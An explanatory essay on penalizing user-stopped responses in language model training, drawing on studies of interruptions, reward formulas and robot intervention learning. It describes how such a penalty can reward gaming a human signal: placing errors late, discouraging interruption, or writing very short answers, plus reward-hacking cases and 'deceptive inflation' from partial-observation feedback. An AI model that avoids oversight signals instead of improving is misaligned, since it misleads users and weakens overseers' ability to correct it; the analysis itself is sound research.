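# Penalizing Stopped Responses: What a Language Model Learns When Being Cut Off Counts as Failure

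## How a stopped response becomes a training example

A language model produces its answers in *tokens*, units that are on average a little shorter than a word. Chat assistants and coding agents display tokens as they arrive, and the reader can halt the answer partway with a stop button in a chat window or the Escape key in a terminal. That action is a *stop*, and the text the model had produced by then is the *partial response*.

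Several companies now train their models on what users do with the output. Stops are a natural candidate because they look like complaints and cost the developer almost nothing to collect. The simplest way to use them is a *stop penalty*, a fixed low reward that a response receives because the user halted it. But a model can reduce its stops either by writing better responses or by writing responses that are no better but that people are less inclined to interrupt, and the penalty does not distinguish between the two. Which one a model would learn depends a good deal on the details of training, so it helps to follow a single response through the process.

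### From the stop button to the log

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to recover a deleted file. The model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each based on all the text so far. The answer opens with "Let me first explain how disks store files," and the user presses stop two sentences later.

The program cancels the stream. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that, where the provider supports cancellation, the model then stops generating and the customer pays for no more output. Because the rest of the answer was never generated, nobody can check whether the fourth sentence would have named the right recovery tool.

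Products differ in what they log when a user stops a response. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, pressing Escape or Ctrl-C cancels the stream and fires an event named Interrupt, once per interrupted turn, according to *Interrupt Hooks in Codex CLI v0.150.0* (2026). A turn that ends normally fires a different event, confusingly named Stop. Anyone building training data from such logs has to identify stopped responses by the Interrupt event, not the Stop event.

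The conversation itself may also contain a trace of the interruption. OpenAI changed the Codex code to add a hidden message to the history when the user interrupts. The change was meant to prevent repeated turns and had nothing to do with training. Without the message, the model could not tell on the next turn that the user had aborted the earlier work, and it might do the work again, even reopening the same pull requests (proposals to change a shared codebase).

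Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from programmers who had opted into public logging. Their logs include a similar note among the user's own prompts, and the researchers had to remove it before sorting the prompts by topic. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns in the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At that rate, a product that handles a million turns a day would log 45,000 stops. The dataset probably misses some of the worst stops, because a session whose output the user abandons entirely never reaches the public repository.

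### From the log to a reward

To train on a log entry, a developer needs a rule that turns the logged event into a number. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes such a rule for a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. If the programmer presses Tab, the tool reports the suggestion as accepted. If the programmer does anything else, or does nothing for ten seconds, it reports a rejection. Training uses these reports directly as the reward, without another model to estimate what the programmer thought. A good suggestion therefore counts as rejected if the programmer takes twelve seconds to read it.

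A rule for stops could be even shorter: a reward of −1 if the log contains the marker and 0 if it does not.

### From the reward to a changed model

Training then treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make sampled text more or less likely according to the reward it received. *SWE-Critix* (2026), which trains a model to judge the work of coding agents, sets out the usual objective. Writing $\pi_0$ for the model at the start of this stage, it is

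$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi$ produced, and $r$ is the reward. The first term is the average reward over many prompts and responses. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. In *SWE-Critix*, the reward is +1 when the model judges the coding agent's work correctly and −1 otherwise. A developer could replace this reward with the stop rule without changing the rest of the formula, because $r$ doesn't have to measure quality.

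Most methods update the weights using the *advantage*, which is the reward minus the expected reward for that prompt. Suppose users stop one in five answers to the question about the deleted file. Under the rule above, the expected reward is −0.2. A stopped answer has an advantage of −1 − (−0.2) = −0.8, so training makes it less likely. A finished answer has an advantage of 0 − (−0.2) = +0.2, so training makes it more likely, even if it was wrong and the user did not notice.

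The update itself has a short form:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The weights $\theta$ move in the direction that would make the response $y$ more likely, multiplied by the advantage $A$ and a step size $\eta$. A negative advantage reverses the direction.

A toy model with two possible openings for this prompt shows the size of the effect. It begins with "Let me first explain how disks store files" 60% of the time and "Check the trash folder" 40% of the time. Each opening has a score, and the probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores. The user stops a response that begins with the first opening. With an advantage of −0.8 and a step size of 0.5 (far larger than a real one), the first opening's score changes by 0.5 × (−0.8) × (1 − 0.6) = −0.16, and the second's rises by the same amount. The odds in favor of the first opening drop from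 1.5 to about 1.09, so the model now begins with it 52% of the time.

The probability of the trash-folder sentence has risen from 40% to 48%, although no user has seen it. Penalizing one text shifts probability to others, but the stop gives no information about which ones should gain it.

A real model generates text one token at a time rather than choosing among whole sentences. In the simplest version of the method, every token of the partial response gets the same advantage, including the harmless ones. Because the same weights produce all the model's text, an update that makes this opening less likely also changes the probability of similar openings on other subjects.

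The developer also needs a way to estimate the expected reward. GRPO, a common policy gradient method, has the model write several responses to the same prompt and averages their rewards. A live product usually shows its user one response, so the developer needs another method, such as a second model that predicts the reward.

The version of the model that wrote the text also matters. Training is *on-policy* when the model learns from text written by its current version. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, stay close to this by turning live use into a new version as often as every five hours (*Improving Composer through real-time RL*). With older logs, a developer may be penalizing sentences that the current model would rarely write anyway.

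*Pulse* (2026) trained an agent to judge when to intervene in a long task and compared two rewards for a mistaken intervention. The untrained agent intervened 494 times in the test. Training with a reward of 0 for mistakes raised the total to 557, while a reward of −1 lowered it to 346. These were the agent's own interventions, not stops by users, but the results give an idea of how strongly a policy can respond to a fixed penalty. With the penalty, 81.2% of interventions were successful, compared with 68.4% with the reward of 0. However, that penalty applied to actions that were actually wrong, whereas a stop penalty applies whether or not the response deserved it.

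### Other signals that resemble a stop

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers therefore look to *implicit feedback*, evidence about quality that comes from what people do. Users click thumbs-down to judge a response, but they stop one to make the text end, and the developer interprets the stop as a judgment afterward.

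When a user presses "regenerate", the log then holds two responses to the same prompt. A developer can compare the two or just count the request against the first one. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues did the latter in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023).

An edit is even more informative. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) assume only that the edited text is better than the original, not that it is ideal, and that is enough to train on. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent Cloud took the code that programmers finally left in their files, trimmed it, and used it as the text the model should have written. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. When a user stops a response, the developer has only an incomplete response,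 with no improved version to train on.

Baumann and colleagues found that users complained after a finished turn for roughly 46% of prompts, about ten times the rate of interruptions. A complaint often contains the correction, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses it to generate a better response to the original request.

In a log, a user's stop is most easily confused with a *length cutoff*, which automatically ends a response at a fixed number of tokens, regardless of content. Both can leave a text that breaks off mid-sentence. But a model can avoid a length cutoff only by writing a shorter response, and it can be warned that the cutoff is coming. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) tests a procedure that inserts a "time's up" message shortly before the limit, so that the model can use its last tokens to give an answer.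 A user's stop comes without warning, and its timing depends on how the particular user judges the text.

### Stops as a sign of dissatisfaction

The idea that people interrupt because they are unhappy is older than today's chat assistants. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020), a paper on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, lists user behaviors that help to detect dissatisfaction. The first two are termination (stopping or cancelling a conversation) and interruption (talking over the assistant while it is responding). The list also includes abandonment, phrases such as "no" or "I said", signs of frustration, and rephrased requests.

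The researchers used these signals to correct how the assistant interpreted requests, for example when it misread a request for a song. An interruption could help show that a turn had gone wrong, and the framework looked at how users rephrased their requests to find out what the right interpretation would have been. One model learned to predict which turns showed dissatisfaction, and the framework used only its confident predictions because the researchers regarded implicit feedback as noisy. A second model, trained on the rephrased requests, picked a better interpretation. The framework never lowered the probability of a response because a user had cut it off. In a comparison on 2,000 requests, the retrained system's interpretation was better in 367 cases and worse in 196, with nearly all the rest tied.

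Some later work is less cautious. *TRACE* (2026), a system for diagnosing failures of AI agents, puts a user's abrupt end to a session in the same high-confidence class as a thumbs-down and gives it full weight. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, observe that clicks, copies and skips provide no definitive negative examples, because a person who did not copy an answer may still have liked it. Whether stops can supply those missing examples depends on why people stop, and some stop because they already have what they need.

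### What researchers have tested

Companies' training on user behavior is well documented, and some reports describe its side effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) rewarded a model for responses likely to draw a "Love" reaction. In the most aggressive version, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because affectionate farewells had drawn "Love" reactions before. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) concluded that models of user signals were too easy to exploit to be optimized directly, and kept them only as an extra score for ranking candidate responses. In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by contrast, human annotators marked stretches of a coding agent's work as positive, neutral or negative, and training on those marks raised the model's score on a standard test of software repair from 54.2% to 59.8%.

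Perhaps the closest case to a stop penalty comes from Slingshot AI, which runs a mental health chatbot. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 user behaviors, including abandoning the session, and combined such predictions into a single reward. When they optimized the chatbot on-policy against this reward, its replies grew from 116 to 253 words, and the extra text added little. But the reward mixed many signals, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them, and leaving a session is not the same as stopping a reply.

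Research on interruption mostly addresses other questions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests how well web-browsing agents carry on after a user interrupts with new instructions. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) is about a listening agent that decides when to cut off another agent's message, rather than the agent being cut off.

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have penalized stopped chat responses and then measured the effect on what the model wrote. This is weak evidence about what companies do in private. Cursor mentions no stop signal in its account of its training, but it doesn't give the full reward rule either. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same traffic, apply the penalty to only one, and compare their stop rates and the quality of their finished answers.

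## What a stop says about the response

A stop penalty treats a response as bad if the user halted it. No published study appears to have checked whether such responses are bad for chat assistants by having people grade a sample of stopped answers. The evidence about coding agents is better, because companies and researchers have logged whole sessions and can see what happened before and after each interruption.

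### Why programmers interrupt

The largest body of data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of Claude Code. Anthropic sampled 500,000 interruptions and had its model Claude infer the reason for each from the surrounding session. Claude then grouped similar reasons, and staff merged a few closely related groups and edited their names.

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
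|---|---|
| The user supplied missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing or deploying | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |
| Reasons not listed | 32% |

The listed reasons cover only 68% of interruptions, and Anthropic notes that its list is not exhaustive. The first two groups, which account for 49%, look like complaints about the work. The next three account for 19% and involve no obvious complaint. Somewhere between a fifth and a half of these interruptions therefore had little to do with bad work, depending on what is in the unlisted third.

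Even the first two groups include stops that a better response would not have prevented. A user may interrupt to supply context they had never mentioned. If nobody told the agent that the company's server runs an old version of Python, its work can be sensible and still need interrupting. A hang may come from the network or a slow command rather than from anything the model wrote. The labels are also a model's guesses, since privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions and users don't have to explain why they press Escape.

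Some stops are plainly deserved. Baumann and colleagues describe a user who asked an agent to change a README file, the document that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

Users in the same dataset also stopped the agent because of what it was about to do. Claude Code has a planning mode, in which it works out an approach before changing any code. Leaving that mode accounts for about 0.1% of all agent actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. These users had seen the plan and wanted to redirect the agent before it started coding. The plan may have been poor, or it may have helped the user notice that the request was wrong.

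Baumann and colleagues also had a model rate the success of each session from 0 to 100, then read the 50 lowest-rated sessions. Interruptions that ended the session before the agent had delivered anything useful were among the most common problems. The low ratings partly reflect the stops themselves, because the researchers had instructed the model to count an abrupt stop against the session and to give the ending heavy weight. This makes the ratings weaker evidence that stops identify bad work.

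Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, asked people why they had stopped an agent. They built an agent that works inside the design program Figma, recorded 12 professional designers using it over 255 turns, and interviewed them afterward with clips of their own sessions. The designers ended the agent's work early in 18 turns (7%), when it had misread the task, when the quality dropped, or when they had thought of a new task for it. A misreading could be a valid interpretation that the designer hadn't intended.

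The same problem did not always lead to a stop. Designers who found the problem easy to explain gave the agent a spoken instruction, and those who found it easier to fix by hand edited the design while the agent worked. Those who were unsure how to step in, or who thought the agent could not do the task at all, stopped it. In an earlier study by the same researchers, six of 10 designers were reluctant to interrupt because they had used other agents and feared that a change partway through would derail the work. A user can therefore let a flawed response continue out of caution.

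### Why experienced users interrupt more

New Claude Code users, with around 10 sessions, interrupt about 5% of turns, while experienced users interrupt about 9%. This suggests that the stop rate is a poor measure of quality, since Claude Code is unlikely to do worse work for experienced users.

Anthropic attributes the difference to a change in how people supervise. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, so a new user who dislikes an action can refuse it and rarely needs to interrupt. With experience, people more often let the agent run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users watch the work and interrupt when it needs redirecting, so an objection that a new user would have made by refusing an action appears in the log as a stop.

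Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more human input. Interruptions do become more frequent as tasks get more complex. Under either explanation, the chance of a penalty depends on the user and the task as well as the quality of the work. Subtracting the expected reward removes some of this variation, but only if the developer's estimate accounts for both the user and the prompt.

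Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, found large differences between people too. Twenty participants each completed 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent, which they could pause or take over from at any time. Some rarely intervened, some intervened often and traded control back and forth, some stepped in briefly and handed the task back, and the rest intervened late and tended to finish the task themselves. Twenty people are too few to establish fixed types, but half of the tasks were the same for everyone, so the tasks alone are unlikely to explain the differences.

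Some participants stopped the agent as a precaution, before it could make a mistake they couldn't undo. They did this particularly on tasks they had to repeat because of earlier errors. A stop penalty would then punish the current attempt for errors in a previous one.

Stops may still be related to quality. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In public data, Baumann and colleagues found that the interruption rate stayed roughly level from January to September 2026. Yet the share of agent-written code that users kept was 59% in the September version of the dataset, up from 44% in the April version. A developer who watched only the stop rate would have missed this improvement, though the comparison is loose because the mix of projects and agents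 also changed.

### Interruptions in speech

Designers of voice assistants have dealt with interruptions for much longer, and they have sorted them by purpose. Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026), in *SpokenUS*, built a simulated caller that interrupts for three reasons:

- **To correct an error.** The system starts to confirm a table for two, and the caller cuts in to say that it is for three.
- **To ask for clarification.** The system mentions that a place is nearby, and the caller asks for the address.
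- **To save time.** The system begins to report that a booking succeeded, and the caller is already saying thank you.

Only the correction implies that the system got something wrong. The researchers had a language model insert these interruptions into existing dialogues, and human raters judged 83% of them appropriate to the context. The dataset therefore shows that people find the three purposes natural, but it can't show how common each is among real callers.

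*τ-Voice* (2026), a test for voice agents, includes time-saving interruptions in its instructions for the simulated caller, who must consider whether the agent has just finished the sentence with all the information the caller wanted. In one test conversation, the agent has done nothing wrong, but the caller interrupts to answer its question about which of two requests to handle first.

In speech, the system also has to work out whether an interruption took place at all. *Duplex Conversation* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examined calls to Alibaba's automated customer service. A simple rule counted an interruption whenever the speech recognizer picked up words with enough confidence while the system was talking. Only 11% of the interruptions it detected were real. The rest were greetings or murmurs such as "uh-huh", background noise, echoes of the system's own voice, and the ends of sentences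 that callers had not finished when the system began to speak. A trained detector that used both the sound and the words did far better. About 91% of the interruptions it detected were real, and it caught 86% of the real ones.

The 11% figure does not apply to text, where background noise can't trigger the stop button. But a developer of a voice assistant who penalized every interruption detected by such a rule would mostly penalize responses that nobody had tried to stop. Even a real interruption could have any of the three purposes above.

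*Jarvis* (Hiraki et al., 2026) treats an interruption as settling who speaks next, but not whether the interrupted message was worth hearing. Its agent takes part in meetings and speaks up when the group misses or misstates a fact. If someone starts talking over it, the agent stops immediately, and only then decides whether to repeat its message, continue from where it left off, or drop it.

Listeners can also interrupt too early. In *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication*, AI agents that could cut off another agent tended to do so before they had heard enough. This shortened the message but often led to more rounds of conversation or worse results. People may well make the same mistake when a careful answer starts slowly.

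### Satisfied stops

Like the caller who has heard enough, a user may stop a response because it has already provided what they needed. This is a *satisfied stop*. Suppose the answer about the deleted file opens with "Check the trash folder." The user finds the file there and presses stop while the model is still describing recovery software. Under the rule from the previous section, this answer receives −1, the same score as the one the user abandoned during an explanation of how disks store files.

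The nearest available measurement is Anthropic's figure of 7% for users who had received enough help. Some of those who wanted to take the next step themselves may also belong in this group. The share in ordinary chat could be quite different. It might be higher, because many questions have a short answer that appears well before the response ends. It might be lower, because a satisfied reader can ignore the remaining text, whereas someone using a coding agent may need to stop it from making further changes.

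When a user stops a response because they have their answer, the stop is a mild criticism, since they didn't need the rest. But the model never generated most of what they didn't need, so the penalty applies to the text that helped. This favors responses that put the answer late.

Search engines that write out an answer have a related problem. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) observes that implicit feedback is harder to use in these systems because users are more likely to abandon a session. A user who leaves may have found the answer in the generated text or given up, and the log can look the same in both cases.

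### Noise in feedback from chat logs

Written complaints should be easier to interpret than stops. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi tested how useful such feedback is for training, using two public collections of conversations: LMSYS, from a site where people compare anonymous models, and WildChat, from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs.

Even finding the feedback was difficult. The researchers labeled every follow-up message in 109 conversations by hand, then had GPT-4o-mini do the same. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

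Praise was sometimes misleading. In the LMSYS logs, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to break its own safety rules, and the user was encouraging it to go along. Complaints were somewhat more reliable. Most seem to have been about the answers themselves rather than refusals to answer, which made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere.

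Training on this feedback nevertheless gave mixed results. One method made responses more likely if users had praised them and less likely if users had complained. Like a stop penalty, it used only whether the feedback was positive or negative. The researchers trained two small models this way, once with each collection of logs, and scored them on an easier test of 80 questions and a harder test of real user requests. Vicuna-7B's score barely changed on the easier test, but on the harder one it fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with the WildChat data. Mistral-7B started with much lower scores and improved on both tests, though it gained almost nothing on the harder one with the LMSYS data.

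Another experiment tested whether complaints at least show which prompts a model most needs to practice. The researchers had a stronger model write new answers, either to prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints or to random prompts, and trained on those new answers. On the harder test, training on the random prompts worked slightly better in all four comparisons, although some of the gaps were tiny. These were small models from 2023, and a current one might make better use of the same data.

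### How many penalties fall on good responses

An invented example shows how this kind of noise affects a stop penalty. Suppose that 20% of a model's responses are bad, and that users stop 30% of the bad responses and 5% of the good ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a stopped response is bad:

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{stop})=\frac{0.20\times0.30}{0.20\times0.30+0.80\times0.05}=\frac{0.06}{0.10}=0.6$$

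For 1,000 responses, the numbers are:

| | Stopped | Not stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Good | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The stop is useful evidence here, since it raises the probability that a response is bad from 20% to 60%. But 40 of the 100 penalties fall on good responses.

With a reward of −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is −0.1, so each stopped response has an advantage of −0.9 and each of the others has +0.1. The advantage averages −0.2 over the 200 bad responses and +0.05 over the 800 good ones. If the mistaken penalties fell on good responses at random, training on enough data would still favor good responses over bad ones. But the penalties are unlikely to be random. Satisfied stops, for example, fall mainly on responses that help early, and collecting more data does not correct that bias.

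The result also depends on how good the model already is. If only 5% of its responses were bad and users behaved as before, they would stop 62.5 of every 1,000 responses, but only 15 of those would be bad. Good responses would receive 76% of the penalties. If a developer kept the same penalty from one version to the next, the training signal would get noisier each time the model improved.

Closer supervision can raise the stop rate without any change in the responses. If users watched more carefully and stopped 60% of bad responses and 10% of good ones, the stop rate would double from 10% to 20%, but a stopped response would still have a 60% chance of being bad.

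### Bad responses that nobody stops

In the original example, users never stop 140 of the 200 bad responses (70%). Real users also raise most of their objections after the response has ended, about ten for every interruption in the data from Baumann and colleagues. The researchers also counted changes of direction by the user as objections, so not all of the later objections were about bad work.

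*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) distinguishes visible failures, which the user notices and reacts to, from invisible ones, where the user doesn't react and may even thank the assistant. One kind of invisible failure is the "confidence trap", which *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) describes as wrong information that the model presents with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts without challenge. For example, the model might assure the user that the deleted file is gone for good when it is still in the trash folder. If the user believes this and reads to the end, the response would receive an advantage of +0.1 in the example above, the same as a correct answer.

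## The objective that a stop penalty creates

The penalty depends only on whether the user stops the response, so a short formula can describe what training will favor.

### The probability of finishing

Divide a response into $n$ parts, such as sentences. Each part $t$ has a *stop probability* $h_t$, the chance that the user stops there given all the text shown so far. A response finishes only if the user lets every part go by, so its probability of finishing, $S$, is a product:

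$$S=(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

If a finished response earns 1 and a stopped response earns $-c$, the expected reward is

$$S\cdot 1+(1-S)(-c)=(1+c)S-c$$

Because $c$ is fixed, the response with the highest $S$ has the highest expected reward. Training on this reward maximizes the chance that the user doesn't press stop. A larger $c$ gives the penalty more weight against other rewards but doesn't change how this reward ranks responses. The simpler rule of −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise has an expected reward of $S-1$ and ranks responses the same way.

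*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* uses the same kind of product for a program that decides when to cut off a model's reasoning. The paper trains that program and keeps the model fixed. With a stop penalty, training instead changes the model's text, while readers keep their own habits. The developer observes only whether a stop happened, not $h_t$, but that is enough for a policy gradient.

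### Three ways to raise it

Suppose the answer about the deleted file has five parts, and the second contains a command that searches the wrong disk. Users have a 2% chance of stopping the answer at each part before the wrong command appears and an 8% chance at each part from then on. The table compares this answer with three alternatives, using $c=1$.

| Version of the answer | Probability of finishing | Expected reward |
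|---|---|---|
| Wrong command in part 2 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Better content: right command in part 2 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Different order: wrong command in part 5 | 85% | 0.70 |
| User half as ready to stop: wrong command in part 2 | 84% | 0.68 |

Correcting the command produces the largest gain. Moving it, or making the user less inclined to stop the response, produces about 70% of that gain but leaves the wrong command in the answer.

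The order of the parts matters here only because each stop probability depends on the earlier text. If each part's stop probability stayed the same wherever the part appeared, reordering the parts would not change the product. The user has four chances to react to a wrong command in part 2 but only one if it appears in part 5.

A cruder way to change the content is to end the answer after its first part. Such an answer finishes 98% of the time, more often than the corrected answer, because each further part adds another chance of being stopped. The penalty alone therefore favors very short answers, and the developer needs some other reward to keep them complete.

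Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training a model partly to say less. Cursor's Tab model suggests code edits and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion with probability $p$ of being accepted has an expected reward of $0.75p-0.25(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Silence is often the right choice for a tool that interrupts a programmer's typing, but rarely for an assistant that has just been asked a question.

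### Why training can find all three

None of this requires the model to plan, or to have any idea that a stop button exists. A model's answers vary by chance, and some of that variation happens to affect how often users stop. Return to the toy model in which each version of an answer has a score that determines its probability. The expected change in the score of version $i$ after one update is

$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,(1+c)\,p_i\,(S_i-\bar S)$$

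Here $p_i$ is how often the model writes that version, $S_i$ is the version's probability of finishing, $\bar S$ is the average over all versions, and $\eta$ is the step size. The formula doesn't include the reason users kept reading, so two versions that are equally common and finish equally often get the same update, even if one is correct and the other is only well arranged.

The factor $p_i$ also favors changes that the model already makes by accident. Suppose the model puts the wrong command last in 5% of its answers and writes the right command in only 0.1%. In nearly all the rest, the wrong command comes in part 2. With the finishing probabilities from the table, the first push toward the late error is about 36 times as large as the push toward the right command.

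*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a policy gradient and a reward from a language model judge. Training rearranged the model's text, changing its private reasoning from about two blocks of around 327 words each to about four blocks of 36 words. It was doubtful that the model accomplished more, because private reasoning had replaced some of the text meant for its visible response, and the judge did not detect this.

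### Robots penalized for human interventions

The closest tested case to a stop penalty comes from robotics, where the method worked well. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave a robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a human intervened and 0 for every other step, with no reward for completing the task. They reasoned that people can often recognize a mistake more easily than they can correct it. For example, when a safety driver brakes just before a collision, the braking indicates that something went wrong shortly before, even though it doesn't show the car how to drive. After intervening, the human could control the robot for a few steps and then hand it back, and the training used those steps too.

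For their simulations, the researchers needed a model of when an expert intervenes. They used this one:

$$P(\text{intervene}\mid s)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q(s,a_{\text{expert}})>Q(s,a_{\text{robot}})+\delta\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total reward expected to follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The tolerance $\delta$ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the expert objects. Here $\beta$ is the probability that the expert intervenes when the robot's action is clearly worse, and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the training objective. With $\beta$ at 0.95, a typical value in the experiments, the simulated expert intervenes 95% of the time when the action is clearly worse and 5% of the time when it isn't.

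The scores come from a reference policy, which can be better than the expert's own driving. For example, an expert may see that a robot is about to miss a hole but be unable to steer it in.

Luo and colleagues then proved a limit on how far the trained robot can fall short of the best possible one. They assumed that interventions follow the rule above, with $\beta$ greater than 0.5, and that neither the expert's own actions nor the reference policy's would provoke an intervention. Writing $V$ for the average total reward that a policy collects on the real task, the result is

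$$V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{trained}}\le\min\left(V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{ref}},\;V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{expert}}\right)+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term on the right is the smaller of the expert's shortfall and the reference policy's. The second allows for errors too small to trigger an intervention. Here $\epsilon$ measures how often the robot's actions differ from theirs, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, discounts later rewards. At $\gamma=0.99$, the product $\delta\epsilon$ is multiplied by 100. The guarantee is therefore limited by the quality of the standard the expert uses to judge.

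The experiments compared these informed interventions with random ones. The scores below are averages over experts of three skill levels. For the pen task, in which a robotic hand turns a pen, the scores are success rates. For the other two tasks, 100 is the performance of a reference expert. The last column gives the scores of a method that imitates the expert's corrections.

| Simulated task | Informed interventions | Random interventions | Imitating corrections (HG-DAgger) |
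|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
| Walker | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 |
| Hopper | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 |

Random interventions worked surprisingly well on average in the walking task, but the results depended heavily on the expert's strength. With the strongest expert, the robot scored 106.5 even when the interventions were random. With the weakest, it scored 19.1 with random interventions and 102.9 with informed ones. This is probably because a strong expert who takes over adds good actions to the training data, whatever the timing. A user who presses stop writes none of the answer, so the results with weak experts are more relevant to chat.

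Those results depend almost entirely on the judge. When Luo and colleagues kept the weakest walking expert but took the scores $Q$ from a poor reference policy, performance fell from 102.9 to 33.6.

The researchers also tested the method with a human operator, who watched a robot arm try to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm and took over with a 3D mouse when the arm seemed to be doing badly. After six rounds, or 20 minutes including resets, the robot succeeded in all 20 test attempts. The same arm also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate in seven rounds. Because the researchers measured success separately from interventions, these results show that the robot learned to do the tasks and not just to avoid interventions.

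### When people intervene inconsistently

Real people are less consistent than the simulated expert about when they intervene. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

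The researchers then compared RLIF with their own method, which estimates the whole range of outcomes an action might lead to and prefers actions whose worse outcomes are acceptable. Their method achieved a 22% higher success rate. RLIF did poorly at plugging in a real USB connector, probably because the operator's view was blocked and interventions came late or in the wrong place.

In addition to learning from interventions, the robot in GAINS receives +10 for completing the task. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a standard training loss, which slows learning from that large reward, success on a box-arranging task fell by 30.7%. Safety violations also fell, because the robot acted too cautiously and made too little progress. Similarly, a language model can avoid being stopped by giving very short answers.

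A low intervention rate can also coincide with worse work. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared several training systems on five real tasks. A system that relied on a human operator needed human control 54% of the time and succeeded in 84% of attempts. One with automated recovery needed human control 14% of the time but succeeded in only 74% of attempts. The paper's own system needed human control less than 1% of the time and succeeded in 90% of attempts. The two measures can therefore improve together, but each has to be checked.

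### Readers judge only the visible text

The theory and the simulations assume that the intervener compares the true consequences of actions, or at least a good estimate of them. As the blocked view of the USB connector suggests, this assumption fails for text. A reader has only the text on the screen, so the stop probability $h_t$ depends on how that text looks to this particular person. The quality of the whole response affects $h_t$ only to the extent that the reader can see it.

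A user can miss an error even when it is on the screen. If the user cannot tell that a command searches the wrong disk, the stop probability stays at 2% throughout, and the wrong answer finishes 90% of the time, just as the right one does. The penalty then does nothing to train the model toward the right command.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied training on feedback from people who see only part of what they are judging. In their theory, a person compares two finished pieces of work, and the model learns to produce whatever the person believes is better. They define $G$ as the true value of the work and $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the value a person would expect from what is visible. Standard training on this feedback maximizes the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$.

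Lang and colleagues compared the policy that looks best with the policy that is actually best. They proved that if neither policy is best in both senses, the best-looking one must do at least one of two things relative to the other: make people overestimate its work more, which they call *deceptive inflation*, or give up real value to keep people from underestimating its work, which they call *overjustification*.

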